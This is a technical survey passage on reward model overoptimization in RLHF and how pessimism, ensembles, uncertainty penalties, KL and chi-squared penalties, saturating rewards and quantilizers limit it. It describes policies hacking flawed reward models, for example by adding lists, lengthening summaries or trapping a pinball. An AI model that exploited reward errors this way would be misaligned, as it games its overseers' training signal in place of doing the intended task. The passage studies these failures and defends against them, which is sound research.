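The first step holds because r(â) is too high by at most Γ(â), the second because â has the highest lower bound, and the third because r(a*) is too low by at most Γ(a*). The pessimist therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*), however uncertain the other options are. For someone who maximizes r instead, the same reasoning limits the loss to Γ(a*) + Γ(â), where â is now the option with the highest r. Γ(â) may be very large, because the data may contain almost nothing about that option.

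The guarantee is weak when the data barely cover the best option. In the case where B's reward is 2, its margin is also 2, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 4.

Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions over many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. It estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, then subtracts the margin. It limits the result to the range between zero and the most reward that is still available, and picks the action with the highest value. With high probability, the loss compared with the best policy π* is at most

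2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

where s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h. The average is over the path that the best policy would take, so the data need to cover only that path. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the other actions badly, or even adversarially.

If there are few enough states and actions to count, the margin can depend on the number of times n that an action appears in the data. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes an algorithm whose margin is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues describe each action in its state by a vector of features φ and assume that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The margin is then

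Γ = c · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where c sets the confidence level and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. Suppose the data contain 100 actions with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). The margin is 0.10c for another action of the common type and 0.71c for one of the rare type.

If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss in this linear setting shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

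### From rewards to comparisons

Learning a reward model from comparisons can exaggerate the scores of rarely tried responses even more. Suppose response A has beaten a reference answer in 90 of 100 comparisons, and response B has won its only comparison with that answer. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for A and infinity for B, because raising B's score always makes its single win more probable. If B is only as good as the reference, it still has a 50% chance of getting this infinite score. Practical methods keep scores finite, but B can still easily score higher than A.

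The log-sigmoid turns the two scores into −0.105 and 0, which shrinks B's lead to about a tenth of a point but leaves B in first place. Ranking by a lower confidence bound reverses the order. At 95% confidence, A's chance of winning is at least about 84% and B's is at least 5%, which correspond to scores of 1.6 and −2.9.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that choosing a policy by the best-fitting reward can fail in this setting. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, as it would be if developers trained only the last layer of a reward model. In an example with four possible responses, the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons n > 1. The pessimistic version loses at most a constant times 1/√n, with high probability.

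The best-fitting reward converges to the truth only in the directions that the comparisons test. It can remain badly wrong about responses that annotators rarely compared. The pessimistic method therefore considers every reward function that is close enough to the best-fitting one, with distance measured by the data. It scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any of these functions and picks the policy with the highest score. For linear rewards, this amounts to subtracting a margin much like Jin and colleagues' margin. Here the matrix in the margin is built from the differences in features between compared responses, because comparisons provide information only about those differences.

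The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, which causes a problem here too. If all responses share a feature, comparisons can't determine its weight, so the margin can become arbitrarily large even though the feature can't affect any choice. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by measuring features relative to a reference vector, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Their method doesn't apply directly to a full neural network, for which they point to approximations such as keeping the policy close to its starting point.

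Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply pessimism to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the closed form for the optimal KL-regularized policy. If π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be β log(π/π0) plus a constant for each prompt. A DPO policy therefore has an implicit reward, which training can overoptimize like any other.

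The PEPO method splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each. It then samples each response with a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the policies gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. For example, if one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the minimums without the correction are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which become 17%, 50% and 33% after rescaling. The second response gains the most because the policies agree on its probability.

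There are too many possible responses to calculate the minimum for each one, so PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the response's minimum divided by the probability that policy assigns to it. If PEPO rejects the response, it draws again. In this example it accepts 60% of draws, and it takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree more.

When the numbers of prompts and responses are finite, Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO that requires the data to cover only one good policy well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires coverage of all policies. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees but required knowing the distribution that produced the dataset's responses, or one close to it. Developers often can't know that distribution, for example when some responses come from a proprietary model such as GPT-4. In experiments,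 PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

### Combining the scores of several reward models

Developers can't calculate an exact margin for a large neural network, so they often use an ensemble. They can set a response's reward to the mean of the members' scores, the minimum score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five reward models score response A at 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, and response B at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

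| Reward | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.99 | 2.0 |
| Log-sigmoid of the mean | −0.049 | −0.049 |

The mean scores are equal, so any curve applied to the mean gives both responses the same reward. The minimum and the variance rule both rank A higher because the models' scores for it agree. With β = 0.1, KL-regularized training with the variance rule multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 20,000, while training with the shaped reward leaves that ratio unchanged.

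The right λ for the variance rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so a value that works for one reward model may be far too large or too small for another.

In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three rules in a set-up modelled on Gao and colleagues' work. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold-standard reward model had 7 billion. The team trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. All five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs the team flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators often disagree at least that much.

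For best-of-n, the team sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, because it offers little protection if one model badly overrates a response.

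In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

Changes in the ensemble's disagreement during training support the pessimistic explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but by only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. Maximizing the mean therefore moved the policy toward responses that the reward models disagreed about. Performance improved noticeably from three members to four but hardly at all from four to five. The gains from ensembles also held with larger reward models and more training data.

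The wrong labels in this set-up were random, which favored ensembles. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and five reward models trained on labels with this bias would probably all learn to reward length.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They tested whether ensemble members were too similar because they shared the same pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models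 for each task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. Among the largest models, accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. When one model picked a response, models with the same pretraining overrated it compared with models that had different pretraining. Ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore miss some of the error.

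The team compared ensembles of five differently pretrained reward models with ensembles of five that shared their pretraining. On Reddit summaries, using best-of-n with the largest reward models and the mean rule, a bigger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's in 90% of cases for different pretraining and 87.3% for shared pretraining. Single reward models averaged 85.3%. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single models and least common with differently pretrained ensembles. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the bigger reward model, so using an evaluator trained on the same data probably makes all the methods look better than they are.

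The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum was generally worse, and penalizing disagreement helped slightly only with the smaller models on Reddit summaries. This suggests that much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging out noise, which doesn't require pessimism. Differences in the reward models' zero points don't fully explain the minimum's poor results, because training included a term that pushed the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

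Eisenstein and colleagues looked for flaws that ensembles did not fix. When they trained a policy to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, since a vague summary has less that could be wrong. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

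The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) later explained this mathematically. It analyzes a policy that is optimal, under a KL penalty, for the mean score of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore eliminates the problem if that average equals the true reward, but if the reward models share a bias, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the biased reward.

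Suppose each model's error on a response is the sum of a shared part and a private part, independent of each other and each with a standard deviation of 1. The total error has a standard deviation of 1.41 for a single model and 1.10 for the mean of five, and it stays above 1 however many models are averaged. Disagreement between the models reflects only the private part, so it would be just as large if the shared part had a standard deviation of 0 or 10.

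The theorem doesn't establish how many reward models are enough in practice. The constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible size of a score. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, this is 10 · e^100. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no new experiments on ensembles because they considered the effect well established.

Shared errors are one case where concave shaping has an advantage. Suppose all five reward models give 3 to a plain answer and 6 to an equally good answer written as a list. The models agree, so the minimum and the variance rule both keep the full lead of 3 points. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the list's relative probability by about 10 trillion. With the reference at zero, the log-sigmoid cuts the lead to 0.046 and the factor to 1.6, but it would do the same if the list deserved its 6.

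### Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles take a lot of compute, because training has to run every member on every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model instead. The model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features. If the features are good and only the weights are uncertain, the problem is linear, and a margin with the same √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) form applies. The matrix Λ now sums over the last-layer features of all the responses in the preference data. The theorem behind this assumes an infinitely wide network, so evidence that the method works for real networks has to come from experiments.

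Unlike an ensemble's disagreement, this margin necessarily grows as a response's features move further from zero in any direction, and it grows fastest in directions the data barely cover. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the margin rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, a comparable total size, did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five such models didn't solve the problem.

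Zhang and colleagues used this margin in two ways. The simpler version subtracts a penalty from each response's reward. In comparisons with ordinary PPO, judged by a combination of GPT-4 and human labels, it won 50%, lost 30% and tied the rest on Reddit summaries, and won 33.5% and lost 27% on dialogues. The second version, AdvPO, searches for the single set of last-layer weights that is worst for the whole policy. As with ensembles, this is less cautious than taking a separate worst case for each response.

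AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% on summaries and by 31% to 20% on dialogues. But it also measured rewards relative to a set of reference responses, which were high quality for the summaries. Against a version of PPO that used the same references, it won on summaries by only 55% to 39%. AdvPO also did much worse without the references, so pessimism alone doesn't explain its large win over ordinary PPO.

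In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on ordinary responses from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well for similar responses and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Curiosity-driven exploration adds this kind of error to an agent's reward as a bonus, while Yu and colleagues subtract it.

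They tested the method with best-of-n, where shaping a single score has no effect. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and they checked whether the chosen answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

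| Test | Reward model alone: best accuracy, then accuracy at n = 512 | Reward minus uncertainty | Uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Subtracting the uncertainty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. The last column shows that choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on the two tests that the predictor had not trained on. The reward model's scores made the choice worse there, which is odd because pessimism should help a system use an imperfect reward. The results show that atypical answers were usually wrong on these tests, which may not hold for tasks where the best answer is unusual.

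The choice of features to predict also mattered. In a separate comparison on GSM8K at n = 512, predicting the reward model's features gave accuracy of up to 81.0%, while predicting a random network's features gave at most 74.9%. The useful signal was therefore how unusual an answer looked in the features used to score it, not just how unusual the text was.

Disagreement between people is another possible source of uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines it with disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates and gives less weight to rewards when either is high. In small gridworlds, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other algorithms, and the method also worked in simulated robot control. Safety violations stayed close to zero with 10% to 30% noise in the annotations. But the annotators were simulated,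 and the method assumes that the reward's error is bounded by an increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. That assumption fails in cases like Eisenstein and colleagues' lists and long summaries.

### Reducing uncertainty with new labels

Pessimism steers a policy away from responses that the reward model has little data about. Developers can instead collect labels for those responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied this over four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new reward model.

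This also produces a different kind of ensemble, whose members were trained on data from different rounds. The team tried using only the latest reward model, the mean or minimum reward across all models so far, and a single model with averaged weights. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Every design still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

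New labels can correct an error that all the reward models share, which an ensemble can't do. If the policy starts writing everything as lists, the next round of comparisons will contain many lists, and judges who find them unhelpful can rank them lower. In these experiments, the gold model's labels could reliably correct such errors because its scores defined the true reward. Human judges who overrate lists, as the reward model does, would confirm the error.

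## KL penalties and quantilizers: caution by limiting how far the policy moves

Ensembles give false reassurance when all their members make the same mistake. Developers don't need to estimate the reward model's uncertainty if they have a reference policy π0 whose responses are rarely disastrous. A policy that stays close to π0 should then rarely go badly wrong, whatever the errors in its reward. How well this works depends on the measure of closeness. A KL penalty is proportional to the average log of the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the trained policy is to give a response than π0 is. Other methods limit the density ratio itself, as does a saturating reward combined with a KL penalty.

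### The adversary behind a KL penalty

A KL penalty looks like a compromise between a high score and familiar behaviour, but it also solves a worst-case problem. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe a game in which an adversary subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response y. The adversary can choose any amounts that satisfy

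Σ π0(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

A negative Δ raises the reward. The sum already equals 1 when every Δ is zero, so the adversary has to raise some rewards to lower others.

The most that the adversary can take from a policy π, on average, is exactly the KL penalty. This follows from

E_π[Δ] − β KL(π ‖ π0) = β E_π[log(π0 · exp(Δ/β)/π)] ≤ β log Σ π0 · exp(Δ/β) ≤ 0

where the first inequality is Jensen's. Both inequalities become equalities when

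Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y))

After this worst-case change, the policy's average reward is E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0), which is the standard training objective. The policy that maximizes this objective therefore also does best against this adversary.

Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, which the reference policy chooses equally often. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy picks the better action 95.3% of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.064 and raises the other's by 0.236, so both rewards become 1.036 and the policy gains nothing by switching between the actions. A policy that always picked the better action would get only 1.031 in its own worst case.

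The rewards also become equal in the general case. For the optimal policy, Δ(y) = r(y) − β log Z, so the adversary subtracts more from a response's reward the higher it scores. The amount doesn't depend on whether the score is accurate, even though the effect resembles a distrust of high scores. Suppose two responses are equally common under π0 and both score 3, but only one resembles the reward model's training data. They get the same density ratio, so the penalty allows for the same error in each. The adversary that Hahami and colleagues describe subtracts more when a response's reward is more uncertain, whereas the limits on the adversary here depend only on π0 and β.

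Rarity under π0 can serve as a proxy for the reward model's unreliability if annotators compared responses from π0, because the reward model then has little data on responses that π0 rarely writes. But the protection grows very slowly with rarity. No term of the sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can't lower a response's reward by more than β log(1/π0(y)). With β = 0.1, this is 1.4 points for a response that π0 writes once in a million attempts. If the reward model overrates that response by 5 points, the guarantee doesn't cover the error. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the gold score no more than stopping early did.

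Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that models first trained with a larger β later did more reward hacking against an ensemble, with damage scores of 31, 43 and 146 in three conditions. However, three conditions are few, and the damage score counts only positive gaps between the ensemble's score and true accuracy, while most of the measured gaps were negative.

### Quantilizers

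Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more direct limit, the quantilizer, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes a score. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people tend to take or the responses π0 generates. It ranks the options by score and samples from the top fraction q. With 1,000 equally likely responses, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the 100 highest-scoring responses at random.

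Any response in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. (If a response straddles the boundary, it gets whatever probability is left over.) The quantilizer's probability Q(y) is therefore never more than π0(y)/q. Let h(y) ≥ 0 be a harm that the score leaves out. Then

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(y) · h(y) ≤ Σ (π0(y)/q) · h(y) = E_π0[h]/q

So the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This bound holds no matter which responses are harmful or how highly the reward model scores them. Suppose one in a million of π0's responses causes 1,000 points of harm, and the reward model scores those responses above all others. A maximizer causes 1,000 points of harm every time. A 0.01-quantilizer does so once in 10,000 responses, for an average of 0.1 points per response.

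The quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy that keeps the density ratio at or below 1/q, because it gives the best-scoring responses as much probability as the limit allows. A policy that exceeds the limit on some response has a weaker guarantee, since all the harm might come from that response.

A limit on KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. A policy could copy π0 99% of the time and otherwise write one particular response that π0 writes once in a trillion attempts. Its KL divergence from π0 would be only 0.22 nats, but it would make that response 10 billion times more likely. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, yet its density ratio never exceeds 10.

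Best-of-n also limits the density ratio. It can return y only if y is among the n draws, and for n > 1 the probability of this is less than n · π0(y). The density ratio therefore stays below n, so expected harm grows by less than a factor of n. Best-of-10 has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer but scores lower on average, because 35% of the time none of its ten draws is in the top tenth. If scores are standard normal, best-of-10 averages 1.54 and the 0.1-quantilizer 1.75.

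Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee is useful. He writes the true reward as the score plus a hidden part, which averages at least −k over the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average score minus k/q. With standard normal scores and k = 0.01, this lower bound is 1.65 at q = 0.1 and 1.93 at q = 0.03, but −6.6 at q = 0.001.

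The guarantee weakens if the score also leaves out benefits. The base distribution may do little harm on average only because hidden benefits in some responses offset hidden harms in others, and the quantilizer might discard the beneficial ones. If the hidden benefit of a response can be as large as c, the lower bound falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c for a 0.1-quantilizer. If hidden harms and benefits are both unbounded, Carey proves that only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

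Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading reward. In one, the agent was supposed to drive a car to a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, it was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

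Quantilizers got a higher true reward than agents trained to maximize the misleading reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. A quantilizer trained on a few hundred demonstrations only approximates the ideal one, so keeping only the best demonstrations can hurt performance more by reducing the training data than it helps by improving its quality.

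MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends heavily on its base distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. The limits multiply across steps, so an agent that quantilizes afresh at each of five steps, with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times more likely than the base distribution does. For a language model, the limit should apply to whole responses, because a tenfold limit on each token would allow a factor of 10^100 over 100 tokens.

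*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to an agent that observes false rewards in some states. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and 10 of the 100 states that reach it are corrupt, the chosen state's true reward averages at least 0.72, even if the corrupt states have a true reward of zero. A maximizer could end up in a corrupt state permanently. The random choice helps less when corrupt states have much higher observed rewards than uncorrupted ones, because a high threshold may then exclude most of the uncorrupted states.

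### How a saturating reward limits the density ratio

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid reward from the goal of writing responses that are probably good. With a KL penalty, it also limits the density ratio. Let p(y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), the probability that y beats the reference response. The ideal policy is then

π*(y) = π0(y) · p(y)^(1/β) / E_π0[p^(1/β)]

Because p is always below 1,

π*(y)/π0(y) < 1 / E_π0[p^(1/β)]

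The right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt, so it limits each response however high its score. The proof of the quantilizer's bound still works with this limit in place of 1/q.

The ideal policy becomes a quantilizer as the sigmoid gets steeper. If we replace σ(r − r_ref) with σ(k(r − r_ref)) and let k grow, p approaches 1 for responses above the reference and 0 for those below it, so the ideal policy approaches π0 restricted to responses above the reference. With the reference at the 85th percentile, this is a 0.15-quantilizer, which makes no response more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as likely as it is under π0. The ordinary log-sigmoid gives a softer version that still gives some probability to responses below the reference.

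Suppose scores under π0 are standard normal, the reference is at the 85th percentile (a score of 1.04), and β = 1. The average of p is then about 0.297, so the limit is about 3.4. With raw scores, the density ratio is exp(r − ½), which is unbounded. Since the shaped policy moves less at equal β, the last column of the table uses raw scores with β = 1.65, which gives the same KL divergence as the shaped reward, 0.18 nats.

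| Score | Density ratio, log-sigmoid | Raw score, same β | Raw score, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 90 | 17 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 13,000 | 360 |

The limit rises quickly as β shrinks, from 8.3 at β = 0.5 to about 280 at β = 0.1. Suppose 0.1% of π0's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and get a huge score. Training with the log-sigmoid can raise that share to at most 0.34% when β = 1 and at most 28% when β = 0.1.

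The limit also depends on the reference and on the number of dimensions. If the reference is five standard deviations above the average score, nearly all responses lie on the straight part of the curve, and the limit at β = 1 rises from 3.4 to about 93. With two dimensions whose scores are independent under π0, the limits multiply, giving about 11. Adding dimensions to make a policy more balanced therefore also lets it move further from π0, unless β increases.

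These results describe the ideal policy, which training may not reach. The ideal policy keeps all the saturated responses in nearly the same proportions as π0. A reinforcement learning algorithm might instead concentrate on a few of them, since their rewards are almost equal and only the KL penalty discourages narrowing. Developers can check for this by sampling responses from the trained policy and comparing their probabilities under that policy and π0.

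Still, the derivation shows that shaping can guard against reward error even when uncertainty is unrelated to the score. The curve limits how much the policy can favour any response, so there is no need to identify which responses are overrated. When the highest scores are correct, though, the same limit makes the policy miss most of the improvement they offer.

### KL penalties when errors have heavy tails

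Limits on the density ratio matter most when extreme scores are not very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under π0 have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π0.

Their construction adds a small amount of probability to extreme scores. Suppose a response from π0 scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies π0, except that it writes responses scoring above 1,000 with a probability of 1% instead of one in a billion. This raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the policy instead writes responses scoring above a million with a probability of one in 100,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If π0's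 scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

If the true reward has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero keeps its average almost the same as under π0, even though the average score can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They claim only that the standard objective gives such policies very high values, not that training must find them.

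KL penalties work much better when tails are light. If the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the ideal policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. In the Gaussian case, where the true reward has variance v and the error has variance w, training raises the average score by (v + w)/β, of which v/β is an increase in true reward.

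That result fails without independence. In an example based on one by Kwa and colleagues, true reward has a standard normal distribution, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have errors, which average zero at every level of true reward and have a variance of 4. As the required score rises, nearly all the responses that reach it come from that range and have large errors, so their expected true reward ends up no higher than 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models seem to have light tails.

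Besides sampling responses at random, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. The best sequence they found scored only a couple of points above typical text, and the base policy, a chatbot, was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 points. That gain is far from catastrophic, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

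### Does a bounded reward escape?

A reward with a ceiling can't have a heavy upper tail, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent the problem. With the log-sigmoid, moving 1% of the probability from responses with a shaped reward of −1.5 to responses near the ceiling of 0 raises the expected shaped reward by about 0.015, whether the raw scores of those responses are 10 or 10 million.

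The designer has to apply the curve to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn about the reverse order, in which training maximizes a bounded function of the *average* score, minus a KL penalty. A tiny share of responses with enormous scores can then raise the average to where the function is nearly flat, while barely increasing the KL divergence. Improving other responses would add almost nothing to the objective, so the policy's true reward stays close to π0's.

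A logarithm isn't always enough. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, then log(1 + r) has a light tail, but (1 + r)^(1/β), the factor by which it reweights π0, has an infinite average when β is 1/3 or less. At the β of 0.2 that Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, the objective would then have no maximum, and ever more extreme scores would keep raising it. (A real model can write only finitely many responses, so in practice the objective would be finite but dominated by the most extreme of them.)

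A reward ceiling should also help when developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. At a fixed KL divergence, this policy may get the most reward by letting quality fall and making its exploits more extreme. If the reward saturates, more extreme exploits add no reward, so sacrificing quality for them no longer increases the total.

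However, an exploit that reaches the ceiling still receives as much reward as an excellent response, so ordinary overoptimization can continue within the limit on the density ratio. Bounding the reward can also introduce error if the true reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped.

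### Penalties that grow with the density ratio

Developers can instead keep the raw score and choose a stricter penalty. Let C be the average of the squared density ratio under π0. It equals 1 when the two policies agree. The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it measures the risk from reward errors better than KL divergence does. If the reward model's mean squared error on π0's responses is ε², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

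E_π[|r − r*|] = E_π0[(π/π0) · |r − r*|] ≤ √(C · ε²)

For example, with ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2. For the policy that wrote a one-in-a-trillion response 1% of the time, C is about 100 million, so the bound is 1,000 points, even though the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats.

With a chi-squared penalty of weight β, the ideal policy is

π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

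where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the density ratio can't exceed 11. The corresponding limit with a KL penalty is e^10, or about 22,000.

Combining a KL penalty with a concave reward can produce the same policy. If developers replace the score r with β log(r − λ) above λ and rule out all responses below it, exponentiating the logarithm makes the density ratio proportional to r − λ, which is the same straight line. The curve log(1 + r) is similar at β = 1, since it makes the density ratio proportional to 1 + r for positive scores. Developers can therefore arrive at the same policy either because they distrust rare responses or because they believe in diminishing returns.

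Huang and colleagues added this penalty to DPO to get χPO, which replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log z, with β(z + log z), where z is the density ratio. Suppose β = 1 and the comparisons imply that one response's reward should be 5 points higher than that of another response whose density ratio is 1. DPO then has to make the better response 148 times as likely as it is under π0, while χPO has to make it only 4.5 times as likely.

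Like PEPO's guarantee, χPO's requires the data to cover only one good policy well. But χPO's guarantee is loose because it contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. This factor is about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β also depends on quantities developers don't know.

### Pessimism when choosing among samples

The same reasoning explains why best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that its loss can contain a term of about √(n · ε²), which increases with n. Suppose a reward model overrates one in 10,000 of π0's responses by one point and scores the rest correctly. Its root mean squared error, ε, is only 0.01. If the overrated responses score highest, best-of-100 returns one of them 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

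A small n avoids these responses but may also miss the best ones. Even with the ideal n, the loss of best-of-n can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, these losses are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-n can do worse because n controls both how widely the system searches and how far it moves from π0.

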